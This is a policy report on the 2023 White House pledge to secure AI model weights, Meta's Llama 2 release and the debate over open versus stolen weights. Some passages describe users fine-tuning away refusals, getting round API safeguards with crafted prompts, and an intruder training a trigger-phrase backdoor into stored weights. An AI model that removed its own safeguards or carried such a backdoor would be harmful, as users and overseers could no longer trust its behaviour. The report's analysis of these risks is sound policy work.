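# The 2023 White House pledge to secure AI model weights, and the signatories that publish theirs

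## The July 2023 pledge on model weights and the release of Llama 2

The White House voluntary AI commitments are eight promises about safety, security and public trust that US President Joe Biden's administration obtained from AI developers. The first seven companies to make them, on 21 July 2023, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The third promise, called the weight pledge in this report, concerns model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The companies promised to protect "proprietary and unreleased" weights from hackers and their own staff. Meta, the owner of Facebook, joined the commitments three days after it released the weights of its newest language model, Llama 2, for public download.

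### Model weights and how developers share them

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The output depends on the model's weights, or parameters, which are numbers the developer sets by training the model on a large body of examples. The largest version of Llama 2 has 70 billion of them. Training is the expensive part, and *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta's paper on the model, puts the computing time for that version at about 1.7 million hours on graphics processors. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model without repeating the training.

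Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and let the public use the model only through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send inputs to the model and receive outputs. Such a model is called an API-only model. Its developer can see how people use it, block particular uses and withdraw access. Other developers let anyone download the weights, which makes the model an open-weight model, whatever its licence and whether or not the developer also releases the code and training data.

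In a report that Biden commissioned by executive order, the NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, described how users can alter a model once its weights are public. They can fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on new data, such as text in a language missing from the original data. They can also compress it or merge it with other models. These changes usually take far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch, and they can serve harmful purposes as well as useful ones. A user with the weights can fine-tune away the safeguards that developers build in, such as refusals of dangerous requests, and pass on the result. Users of API-only models sometimes get round safeguards too, with cleverly worded prompts or fine-tuning services that the developer sells, so the two kinds of model differ only in degree on this point.

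A developer can switch off a model it offers only through an API, but it cannot retrieve copies of weights it has published. A hosting platform such as Hugging Face can delete a file, but people who already have it can share it by other routes. Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research on AI risks, treats the release of weights as irreversible.

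People who run a model on their own machines also do not have to send their data to its developer, which is an advantage in medicine and finance. However, the developer cannot see how they use the model.

Instead of keeping weights private or publishing them, a developer can give them only to vetted researchers, or release a model in stages and watch for problems before widening access. Meta had tried the first approach with the original LLaMA, offering it to researchers on request, but the weights leaked online in March 2023.

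How much harm a release adds depends on what people could do without it. The NTIA defines marginal risk as the extra risk from public weights compared with closed models, other technologies such as search engines, and weights already in circulation. The agency added that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to publish another. It also admitted that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence for holding a model back may arrive only after its release.

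### The release of Llama 2

Meta published Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each with a base version and a version tuned for conversation. Meta (2023) announced that the models were free for research and commercial use and argued that openness was also safer, because outside developers could test the models and find faults quickly. Microsoft was Meta's "preferred partner" for the launch and offered Llama 2 on its Azure cloud service, and Amazon's cloud division offered it too. Three of the seven companies at the White House that Friday were therefore already supplying the model.

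Meta trained a fourth size of Llama 2, with 34 billion parameters, but delayed its release because the company had not had enough time to red-team it (deliberately attack it in search of dangerous behaviour). Touvron and colleagues disclosed the delay in a footnote. They also acknowledged that they had tested only in English and could not cover every scenario, and they left it to people who built products on Llama 2 to run their own safety tests.

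Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* allows users to copy, modify and redistribute the weights for free, but they may not use the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. They must also follow a policy that bans uses including weapons development and writing malware. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the release had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse.

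Robison (2023), in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, listed the rivals that the threshold seemed to shut out: Snapchat, with 750 million monthly users, the Chinese app WeChat, and TikTok, which one forecaster expected to pass 800 million that year. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Robison that Llama 2 was not fully open source but was far more open than other state-of-the-art language models of the preceding few years. Critics of Meta's use of "open source" had a point, since the term traditionally excludes limits on who may use the software. The restrictions make no difference to security, however, because anyone who accepted the terms could obtain the weights, including a thief or a saboteur.

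The terms also give Meta no practical way to recall the weights. If a user breaks the agreement, Meta may terminate it, and the user must then delete the files. But Meta cannot check whether the files on a user's computer have been deleted, and the NTIA observed that licence restrictions of this kind can be hard to enforce.

Meta refers to its "proprietary Llama 2" in the same licence that permits the public to copy it. The word "proprietary" is relevant to the pledge that followed because its use here shows that a company can hold the rights to weights and still publish them.

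### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the commitments. The pledge on model weights is under the security heading and begins with a commitment to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". A short paragraph then explains this commitment in four parts.

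- The companies will treat the unreleased weights of the models in question as "core intellectual property", especially with regard to cyberattack and insider threats. An insider threat is the risk that somebody with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor, takes or leaks the weights.
- They will limit access to the weights to people "whose job function requires it".
- They will set up a "robust insider threat detection program", in line with the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets.
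- They will store the weights, and work with them, in an appropriately secure environment "to reduce the risk of unsanctioned release".

The pledge sets no technical standard for any of the four parts. The insider programme is to match what the company already does for its other secrets, and each company decides what counts as an appropriately secure environment. The pledge also doesn't define "unsanctioned release", which in ordinary English means that weights get out without the developer deciding to release them, through theft, a leak or an internal mistake.

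A scope clause at the top of the list narrows the pledge further. Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". As examples of that frontier the White House gave OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan, with OpenAI's DALL-E 2 for images. A model that passes the test is in scope. (For the companies that joined in September 2023 the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.)

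By Meta's own measurements, Llama 2 did not exceed that frontier. Touvron and colleagues reported a large gap between its largest version and both GPT-4 and the large version of PaLM 2. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, Llama 2 scored 68.9, GPT-4 scored 86.4, and PaLM 2 scored 78.3. On HumanEval, a programming test, Llama 2 scored 29.9 and GPT-4 scored 67.0.

The White House also issued a fact sheet on the day of the announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In it, the White House called model weights the most essential part of an AI system and wrote that the companies agree it is vital that the weights be "released only when intended and when security risks are considered". The list of commitments contains no equivalent statement.

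The first half of that condition, "only when intended", addresses theft and leaks, like the pledge. The second half goes further because it also applies a requirement to intentional releases. The requirement is light. Somebody must consider the security risks, but the White House did not specify who, how, or what finding should stop a release. The wording was evidently deliberate, since the White House repeated it in its fact sheet for the next group of companies, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). But the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text of that second group's commitments, has the same pledge on weights as the July text and again omits the sentence.

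Other commitments on the July list do apply to intentional releases. The companies promised in the first to red-team models in scope before major public releases, with attention to biological, chemical and cyber risks, and in the sixth to publish reports on the capabilities and limits of new models. Neither commitment distinguishes between models the public can download and models available only through an API.

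The commitments were voluntary, and a company that broke the weight pledge faced no penalty under it. Four days after the announcement, the law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) concluded that the commitments "lack any enforcement mechanism", though it also considered them the administration's most serious step yet towards regulating AI. The reporters O'Brien and Miller noted that the companies had agreed to some outside oversight without any detail on who would audit them or hold them to account. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House presented them as a first step towards binding obligations.

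Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, represented the company at the White House. In the remarks printed in FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*, he welcomed the commitments as a first step towards "responsible guardrails" and called on technology companies to be transparent about how their systems work. He did not mention weights or the release of Llama 2 earlier that week.

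### The signatories that publish weights

Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), bringing the number of signatories to sixteen.

Other signatories besides Meta also publish weights. In its report, the NTIA named Google, Microsoft and Stability AI alongside Meta as developers that had released models, unlike the many that give the public little or no access to the inner workings of their systems.

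OpenAI joined this group on 5 August 2025, two years after the pledge, when it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight models since 2019. Its terms are looser than Meta's. OpenAI released the models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not limit how many users a licensee can have (*Introducing gpt-oss*, 2025). OpenAI stated that the larger model performed close to o4-mini, one of its API-only models. At least five of the sixteen signatories have therefore promised to protect unreleased weights and also chosen to publish some.

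Companies that never joined the commitments also publish model weights. They include the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose open-weight models R1 and Qwen performed comparably to leading closed models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Meta's case raises the questions of whether signing the pledge was consistent with having released Llama 2 three days earlier, and whether the pledge has ever constrained a release by any signatory.

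## The case that open release is consistent with the pledge

The simplest defence of Meta is that the weight pledge concerns who decides whether weights leave a company, and Meta itself decided to publish Llama 2. A publishing house may lock up a novel's manuscript, show it only to the editors who work on it and dismiss anyone who leaks a chapter. Selling the book later doesn't break the house's rules, because they exist to let it choose when to publish. In the same way, Meta can guard a Llama model during development and publish it later without contradicting itself.

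The wording of the commitments fits this defence. The companies promised to protect "unreleased" weights and to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned" release, and both words imply that a company may choose to release its weights. The White House also expected intentional releases, since it wrote in its fact sheet that weights should be released "only when intended". A year later, NTIA (2024) advised the government to monitor risks from open-weight models but not to restrict those then available. That advice would be surprising if the pledge had been intended to discourage publication, though it is weak evidence of what officials meant in July 2023.

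Critics of the pledge also read it as allowing open release. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) collects comments by researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In it, Paul Scharre called the sentence about intentional release "a gaping hole" in the commitments. His criticism makes sense only if the pledge allows companies to publish their weights.

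Meta's models show the difference between a leak and a deliberate release. Outsiders obtained the weights of both the original LLaMA and Llama 2, but the first set leaked in March 2023, while Meta chose to publish the second in July. Kahn (2023), in *There may be less to Meta’s White House A.I. pledge*, wrote that another such leak would clearly violate the pledge. He overstated this, because the companies promised to invest in safeguards, and a company that does so can still have its weights stolen. But he was right that the pledge is aimed at events like the leak.

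### Meta's statements

Kahn, the AI editor of Fortune, asked Meta in July 2023 how its support for open-source AI fitted with the pledge. A spokesperson gave the company's usual reasons for openness, saying that it spreads the benefits of AI widely and lets an open community keep finding and fixing vulnerabilities. The spokesperson added that Meta and "select external partners" had tested Llama 2 with the prompts they thought most likely to produce criminal, hateful or otherwise harmful material.

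None of this explains how a company can promise to protect weights and also publish them, but Kahn offered an explanation. He expected Meta to say, whenever it published a future model, that it had considered the security risks. That defence depends on the fact sheet and on the quality of the testing behind it. The ownership argument is stronger because it relies only on the text of the commitments.

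Nick Clegg defended the release of Llama 2 on different grounds. In The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’* (2023), published two days before the White House announcement, he argued that many warnings about AI concerned models that did not yet exist. He also said in GPB's *Meta president of global affairs Nick Clegg expresses confidence* that an "army of experts" would now be able to track how people used the technology.

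Clegg wrote in the Financial Times that future advances "may necessitate a different response" from openness, according to National Technology News' *Openness around AI is ‘the way forward’*. If whether to release a model openly depends on the model, a company has to be able to hold each one back until it has assessed it.

Meta had decided against publishing a model at least once before the pledge. According to GPB, the company dropped a plan in June 2023 to release an open-source version of Voicebox, a model that reproduces human voices, because it feared people would use it to deceive. At a Meta event in 2024, according to City AM's *Meta president Nick Clegg says AI can’t be kept*, the company's vice president of AI research, Joelle Pineau, said it had decided "after a good amount of reflection" to keep a speech tool closed.

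Meta (2023) gave the fullest statement in a reply dated 20 October 2023 to the British government, which had asked AI companies for their safety policies ahead of its AI Safety Summit. Meta restated the weight pledge almost word for word, applying it to "our unreleased AI model weights for frontier AI systems", as the White House had defined them, and promised to treat these weights as core intellectual property.

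Meta promised to reduce the risk of "unapproved release", where the White House had written "unsanctioned release". The words mean much the same, but "unapproved" makes it slightly clearer that someone at the company has the authority to approve a release. Meta also promised to "work with" the weights in a secure environment, where the original says "storing and working with" them. Meta gave no reason for either change, and both look like ordinary paraphrase. Dropping "storing" probably wasn't meant to exclude stored copies, since it would make little sense to protect weights only while engineers are using them.

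In the same passage, Meta said it matched its computing environments and insider threat programmes to the sensitivity of each project. Its projects ranged from "purely open source research on public data" to proprietary models inside consumer products. This suggests that a research model built from public data and intended for publication could have lighter security than a model Meta did not intend to release.

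Elsewhere in the reply, under a heading on vulnerabilities that people find after a release, Meta defended its record of publishing. It had released more than a thousand models and software frameworks over the previous decade, and it believed that outside contributors helped to find risks faster. But it also wrote that "not every model or technology is appropriate for open source licences". Meta never connected this passage with the one on security. Together they describe a coherent policy, in which the company protects its models according to their sensitivity and then decides which ones to publish. (Outside scorers later graded what the reply disclosed about security, which is a separate matter from whether the policy is coherent.)

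In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that open source is "necessary for a positive AI future" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He also argued that keeping American models closed, as some people wanted, would fail to keep them from China, because America's adversaries are good at espionage, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are far from operating in a way that would make stealing one difficult.

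If Zuckerberg was right, keeping weights private does less to stop a capable foreign government than it appears to, so publishing them helps that government less. But his claim also undermines the ownership argument, because a company can choose when to publish only if it can keep the weights private until then, and he doubted that most technology companies could stop a determined spy. He was writing about the industry in general, but Meta had promised a year earlier to build safeguards against this kind of theft.

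### The trade-secret comparison

In the White House text, the companies promised to guard unreleased weights as they do their "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". Trade-secret law treats theft and publication by the owner as opposites, even though both give other people the information.

The US federal definition of a trade secret (18 U.S.C. § 1839) has two main conditions. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue a person who takes it by theft, bribery, electronic espionage or breach of a duty of secrecy.

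Weights on a company's private servers fit this definition well. Tim Fist, another CNAS researcher, said that training a frontier system costs tens of millions of dollars and called the commercial value of such systems huge. The pledge's steps, such as limiting access to staff who need it and watching for insider threats, are the kind of measures an owner would cite in court to show that it had tried to keep the weights secret.

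An owner can also end the protection. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court said that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no duty to keep it confidential loses the property right in it. Once Meta lets the public download a model, it has no secret left to protect. But publishing the model does not show that Meta's earlier precautions were insincere, because the law sets no minimum period for keeping a secret.

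Theft can also destroy a secret. If a thief posts the weights online and they become generally known, the owner may lose the secret's legal protection without having chosen to give it up. The owner can still sue the thief, but a court cannot make the weights secret again, so preventing the theft protects the owner better than suing afterward.

### Why a company guards weights it plans to publish

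One reason for Meta to protect weights that it intends to publish is that it needs time to test them first. Meta delayed the 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to allow more red-teaming, and a thief could have released the model before that work was finished. Meta told the British government that it had tested whether its models could help people make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and that it had mitigated the "marginal" problems it found. Such fixes are of little use if an earlier copy without them is already circulating.

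Some of the testing Meta cited in the same reply came too late to inform its decision to publish Llama 2's weights. More than 2,500 people probed models from several companies at the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2023, but the weights had been public for weeks by then. The results could still improve later models.

A company also wants to control the terms of a release. Someone who steals Meta's weights has not accepted the restrictions in its licence, and neither has anyone who receives a copy from the thief. An early leak would spoil a launch that Meta had arranged with partners such as Microsoft.

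Some versions of a model are never meant for the public. Developers save copies throughout training, including some from before the model has learned to refuse dangerous requests. This is a weaker reason to secure the unpublished versions of Llama 2, since Meta published the base versions too. OpenAI's gpt-oss is a clearer case. To estimate what an attacker could do with the weights, OpenAI used biology and cybersecurity data to train versions that would not refuse requests in those fields. It published gpt-oss but not those versions, and stealing them would have saved an attacker the work of making them.

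Finally, an intruder may want to change the weights instead of copying them. Someone who can alter the stored file could train in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a user enters a particular phrase. The model might then write code with a security flaw, for instance, but otherwise behave normally. If nobody noticed, the company would distribute the altered model under its own name. Users can check that their download matches the file the company published, but that check can't detect changes made before publication.

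Tampering is harder to repair in an open-weight model than in an API-only model. Michael Depp of CNAS pointed out that a company can fix a model behind an API for all its users at once, whereas people who run Llama 2 have to patch their own copies. A company that publishes weights therefore has more reason to protect them from alteration before release than a company that keeps its weights closed. The pledge covers tampering only indirectly, since the stated purpose of the secure environment is to prevent unsanctioned release.

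### How much a thief gains

Publishing a model's weights limits how long a thief can benefit from having stolen them. Suppose a company plans to publish its weights on 1 September, and a thief copies them on 1 July. The thief has a two-month head start over the public. From 1 September anyone can download the same file, and the stolen copy offers no further advantage. A theft on 25 August would give a head start of one week.

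If the company never publishes the model, the thief's advantage has no such end date. It shrinks only as other developers build or publish equally good models, which might take months or years. A planned publication date therefore limits what a thief can gain, so a company might reasonably spend less on protecting a model it is about to publish.

However, a company can change its plans. Suppose the company in the example discovers in August that the model gives useful help with a biological weapon, and cancels the release. The effects of the 1 July theft now have no end date either, and the thief holds a model that the company has judged too dangerous to share. Nobody could have known this in July. So if testing is to influence the decision to publish at all, the company has to protect the weights until it decides, as though it might never publish them.

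### What compatibility leaves unsettled

By these arguments, Meta did not contradict itself, but the pledge may still have changed nothing. Meta told the British government that the commitments reflected "things that we have been building into our products for years". Fist similarly noted that companies obviously have a financial incentive to protect their weights. But according to FedScoop, a White House official told reporters that some of the commitments would change what the companies were doing. In FedScoop's account, the official did not single out the weight pledge or Meta.

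The ownership argument also depends on why weights need protection. Besides money, Fist gave the reason that weights contain the system's capabilities, some of which may be dangerous. A company that publishes its weights gives up their commercial value as a secret, which it is entitled to do. But if the capabilities are dangerous, other people bear the risk, and publication gives far more people access to the weights than most thefts would.

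## The case that the pledge left out the decision that mattered

Critics of the weight pledge object that the companies promised to stop other people from releasing their weights but accepted almost no limits on their own releases. A deliberate release usually gives far more people access to a model than a theft does, so the critics think the pledge dealt with the smaller problem. They mostly don't accuse Meta of breaking the pledge.

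Jeremy Kahn raised the objection in Fortune on 25 July 2023, four days after the announcement. He thought it would not be enough for Meta to consider a release's risks, because users can retrain a published model to drop its safeguards. Kahn called this "the fundamental problem with open-source A.I." and wrote that the Biden administration had "not yet fully come to terms with this dilemma". He also wrote that nobody can guarantee the safety of open-source AI. Nobody can guarantee the safety of API-only models either, but their developers can at least respond when somebody gets round the safeguards.

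In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien counted the lack of detail on release decisions among the "most notable omissions" from the announcement. They were not surprised, because Meta had published some of its most advanced models, most of the other companies were more reluctant, and there were business incentives on both sides. The seven companies had no common position on release, but they could all agree to oppose theft, presumably because none of them wanted its own models stolen.

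Ee and O'Brien noticed a similar gap in the promise to test models before release. The companies did not explain how the results would affect their decision to release a model. They did not say, for instance, whether senior staff would have to see the results first, or whether outside experts would test the final version or an earlier one that might still change. A company could apparently test a model, find a serious danger, report it and publish the weights anyway without breaking any of these promises.

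Other critics objected to Meta's releases without mentioning the pledge. On 29 September 2023, protesters gathered outside the company's San Francisco office to oppose what they called "irreversible proliferation". In the announcement, which insideHPC published as *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), the organiser Holly Elmore said that Meta could not recall its weights even if a model turned out to be unsafe. She wanted AI regulated like medicines or aircraft, so that models are safe before release. Peter Park, a researcher at MIT, said that people were already using widely released models to make non-consensual pornography, and that Llama 2 and its successors would help criminals and hostile states with fraud and propaganda. An IEEE Spectrum article, quoted in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*, reported the protest and noted the opposing view that only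 an open approach can make AI trustworthy.

David Evan Harris worked on Meta's civic integrity and responsible AI teams until 2023. In *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, Harris (2023) called open-weight models "unsecured" because their developers choose not to secure the weights and because he considers the models a security threat. The word suggests a contrast with the pledge to secure weights, but Harris did not draw it, and he cited the White House commitments only for what they said about watermarking.

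Harris wanted a pause on new releases of such models until developers had met a list of safety requirements. He accepted that some open-weight models pose no threat, and he would let a company publish its weights if it could show that nobody can repurpose the model for harmful misuse. This test is much stricter than the White House fact sheet's, which a company can pass by considering the risks. In his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Harris called the commitments "positive steps. But not enough" (*Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*, 2024). He argued that voluntary restraint fails because a less responsible company takes the place of the one that holds back.

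### Theft compared with publication

Behind these criticisms is a comparison between stealing a model and publishing it.

1. A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model and alter it outside the developer's control.
2. A company that publishes the same weights gives this ability to anyone who can download the file, including the would-be thief.
3. If the theft would have been dangerous because of what the thief might do with the model, the thief can do the same things with the published copy.
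4. Publication also supplies people who would misuse the model but could never have stolen it.

If stealing a model's weights is dangerous because the thief could misuse them, publishing them is at least as dangerous, unless the additional people who receive them reduce the harm.

Harris's account of who might misuse AI supports the fourth step. He estimated that there are hundreds or even thousands of capable hostile groups, such as militaries, criminal syndicates and terrorist organisations. Only a few, mostly the intelligence agencies and militaries of wealthy states, could train a model close to the best that companies publish. Harris compared this to nuclear weapons, saying that the failure to eliminate them is no reason to stop limiting how many states have them. The same few groups are probably also the most likely to succeed in breaking into a well-defended company. The others depend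 on someone else to make the weights available.

The comparison assumes that the thief and the public receive the same version of the model. A thief might instead take an early copy that the developer has not yet tested and repaired. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not make the published version much safer, since users can undo that training. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a chapter of the agency's 2024 report on open-weight models, describes a repair that may last longer, in which the developer weakens the model's ability to produce dangerous information before releasing the weights. The agency added that researchers had a limited understanding of how well different safeguards work. If such a repair lasted, publishing the repaired model could be less dangerous than losing the original to a thief.

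The argument fails altogether if theft is harmful for a reason other than misuse. Suppose a company spends $50 million training a model, and a competitor steals it and sells access at half the price. The company loses income it had counted on. If it had published the model instead, it would have given up that income by choice, perhaps because it expected to earn more from other products that use the model.

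The argument also fails if theft is dangerous because the thief would be the only outsider with the model. An intelligence service might steal a model that is very good at finding flaws in software and use it against countries that have nothing comparable. Publication would end that advantage, because the countries under attack could use the model too.

However, governments fear more than a rival state's exclusive possession of a stolen model. Ee and O'Brien reported that senior US officials, including Paul Nakasone, the head of the National Security Agency, had warned that adversaries such as China might steal American companies' models to get ahead. If China is behind and the fear is that a stolen model would help it catch up, publishing the weights would help it in the same way, though other countries would catch up as well.

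The pledge contains both commercial and security reasons for protecting weights. Its trade-secret language is commercial, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) summarised the pledge as "treating model weights as core intellectual property". But the White House put the pledge under the heading of security. The government had also given the leading AI companies cybersecurity briefings, according to a White House adviser cited by Ee and O'Brien.

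Whether the pledge has a gap depends on its purpose. If it was meant to protect the companies' investment, there is no gap, because an owner who publishes its weights gives them up by choice. But the pledge covers theft and omits publication, which is an easier way for people to get the weights, so it has a gap if it was meant to keep dangerous capabilities away from those who would misuse them. This second purpose better explains why a government would ask for the promise, since companies already have a financial reason to protect valuable secrets. However, a government might also want to prevent theft by a rival state even if it sees little danger in what criminals could do with the model, so the critics' reading is not the only plausible one.

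### What defenders and researchers gain

Supporters of open release reply that publishing a model's weights also gives them to people who can reduce the harm, such as security teams and academics. A thief has no reason to share stolen weights with these groups.

The NTIA described several such benefits. Security teams can adapt an open-weight model to detect attacks without sending confidential data to an outside company. Researchers without their own models can look for faults and work on safeguards. Outside auditors can check a developer's safety claims. The NTIA considered access to the weights necessary for most useful testing, though not sufficient for the most thorough kind. Meta (2024) told the agency during its consultation that openness leads to "better, safer products".

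Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends on the type of harm. Suppose a model can find flaws in the software that hospitals use. If one gang steals it, the gang can search for flaws while the hospitals' security staff have no equivalent tool. If the developer publishes it, other gangs can search too, but the hospitals can find and repair flaws before an attack. Publication could then do less damage than the theft if the hospitals have the staff and money to act quickly. Many probably don't, which weakens the reply. By contrast, having a copy of the model doesn't protect a woman whose colleague uses it to make fake sexual images of her.

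Even where defenders benefit, they may not need the weights to be public. A developer could give vetted security teams access through its own servers, and the NTIA acknowledged that many developers do their most effective research on cyber defence internally. The case for publication is stronger for research that a developer's restrictions would prevent. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers of closed models regularly retire them, which stops other scientists from repeating earlier experiments. Some studies also need models without safety filters, for example to simulate how people behave online, including when they are abusive.

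Kapoor and colleagues also argued that open weights let more people decide what model behaviour is acceptable and help smaller companies compete in products built on AI. They doubted that open weights would do much about concentration among suppliers of chips and computing power, and noted that some research, such as tracing a model's biases to its training data, requires more than the weights. The benefits are real and are reasons to accept some additional risk, but most have no bearing on whether publication increases misuse, and someone still has to judge how much risk to accept.

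### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues examined the critics' assumption that misuse of open-weight models adds much harm. They proposed six steps for measuring this added harm, or marginal risk. The paper's 25 authors included Joelle Pineau of Meta and people from universities, Hugging Face and Mozilla. They applied the steps to two kinds of misuse and got very different results.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making fake sexual images of real people |
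|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups target public figures and people they know |
| 2. Assess the existing risk without open models | Attackers already use automated tools | People already use photo editors and face-swapping; users of one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images of women |
| 3. Assess the existing defences | Organisations use several layers of security and pay people who report flaws | Online platforms can remove images, and a nonprofit coordinates removals |
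| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | The authors knew of no successful malicious use of open models for this purpose | Open models let non-experts make images of specific people, and victims have suffered documented harm |
| 5. Judge how easily people can defend against the new risk | Defenders can use the same technology and have better access to their own systems | Nobody can withdraw the models, though platforms can act against specialised versions and the images |
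| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep investing, and better models don't greatly change the balance | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

The paper rates the marginal risk of open models as low for finding software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images. The first rating dates from February 2024 and depends on the assumption in the last row, so it is weak evidence about models released since then. A general claim that open weights are safe, or that they are dangerous, is hard to defend because the risk differs between types of misuse and changes as models improve.

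Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found that six of the studies had incomplete analyses. A common problem was the lack of a baseline. Researchers might show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens without checking whether a search engine gives the same information. Kapoor and colleagues concluded only that the six studies could not, on their own, show that open models had increased the risk to society, not that the studies were wrong.

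This is a good reply to critics who assume that every powerful model is dangerous, but it does less to defend the pledge's distinction between theft and publication. If a model gives criminals no more help than a search engine, publishing it adds little risk, but criminals also gain little by stealing it, so the companies have to justify their security on commercial grounds or by the threat from rival states. If a stolen model would give criminals substantial new help, publishing it would normally have a high marginal risk too.

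Much of the disagreement is about who must provide evidence. Kapoor and colleagues wanted people who claim that open models increase risk to show by how much, while Elmore and Harris wanted developers to show that a model is safe before they publish it. Because nobody can recall published weights, waiting for evidence of harm is riskier than with an API-only model. But requiring proof of safety could keep harmless models from the public indefinitely, since a developer can't test every possible use.

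The paper also acknowledges that its framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model. The framework has no method for weighing the risks of a release against its benefits, and it does not cover risks that nobody has thought of yet. A company that followed all six steps would understand the known risks better, but it would still need a rule for deciding how much risk is too much. Ee and O'Brien had found no such rule in the White House announcement.

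### The NTIA's advice

The NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024, a year after the pledge. In the policy chapter, *Recommendations*, the agency found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open weights were appropriate at the time or that they never would be. It argued that banning releases would also make the missing evidence harder to collect. Axios (2024) reported the same day that the agency had decided open-source models "should be embraced", a less cautious position than the agency's own.

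The agency recommended that the government monitor open-weight models by gathering evidence about their capabilities, risks and benefits, then comparing that evidence with thresholds chosen in advance for each type of risk. If a risk crossed its threshold, the government would consider a response, which could range from controls on dangerous materials to a ban on publishing certain weights.

Supporters of open release can fairly cite this as official backing for leaving the models of 2024 unrestricted. The agency stated that no model available in mid-2024 gave more help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons than information openly available on the internet. But it expected that future models might be more dangerous, especially if developers trained them on specialised data or improved their reasoning.

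The report also supports part of the critics' case. The NTIA wanted the government to set criteria for which models should be tested before their developers publish the weights, with public results where possible. The White House commitments had no separate check for publishing weights. The agency also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks, so its advice to monitor instead of restricting relied on abilities that the government still had to build.

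### How far open models trail closed ones

The time available for monitoring depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. The NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between when leading closed models gain a capability and when open-weight models do. During that time, officials can test the closed models to learn what the open ones will soon be able to do. Restrictions work best before the capability appears in an open-weight model, because afterwards it may be impossible to remove.

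Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by about four months. The strong results for Chinese open-weight models in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also suggest a small gap. The gap may be wider for some dangerous capabilities and narrower for others, which an overall estimate would not show.

Suppose an API-only model gains a dangerous skill in January, and an open-weight model matches it in May. A thief who steals the first model in February gets the skill three months before anyone can download the second. Perfect security at the first company would prevent the theft, but the thief could still download the second model in May. If the aim is to prevent misuse, a short lag therefore limits what the weight pledge can achieve, even if every company keeps it. The short lag also gives governments and security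 teams only a few months to prepare before the skill is available to everyone.

This strengthens the critics' claim that decisions about whether to publish matter more than theft. But it also helps companies that want to publish. A developer deciding in June whether to release a model with the same skill can argue that the skill is already available, so the release would add little risk. The developer that published in May could not have pointed to other open models in this way, because its own was the first to have the skill. It would have had to show that its release added little risk compared with closed models and other existing tools.

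The lag is partly a result of the companies' own choices, and it would grow if the leading publishers of open-weight models held back their best work. But the sixteen signatories could not control it by themselves, because companies outside the commitments also publish strong models. Harris's warning about less responsible competitors therefore counts against a voluntary promise on publication as much as against the promises the companies did make. The NTIA wrote that restrictions on weights would depend heavily on agreement between countries.

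As of August 2026, the US government had not decided how to treat open weights. According to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, the Trump administration's new voluntary framework for reviewing AI models apparently left out open-weight ones. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* reported that the administration was considering adding them.

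## Which models and which decisions the wording covers

Defenders and critics of the weight pledge mostly agree that it left Meta free to publish Llama 2. It is less obvious what the pledge did cover, but a reader can work it out for any given model by asking three questions in order.

1. Is the model in scope, meaning powerful enough for the commitments to apply?
2. Are its weights unreleased?
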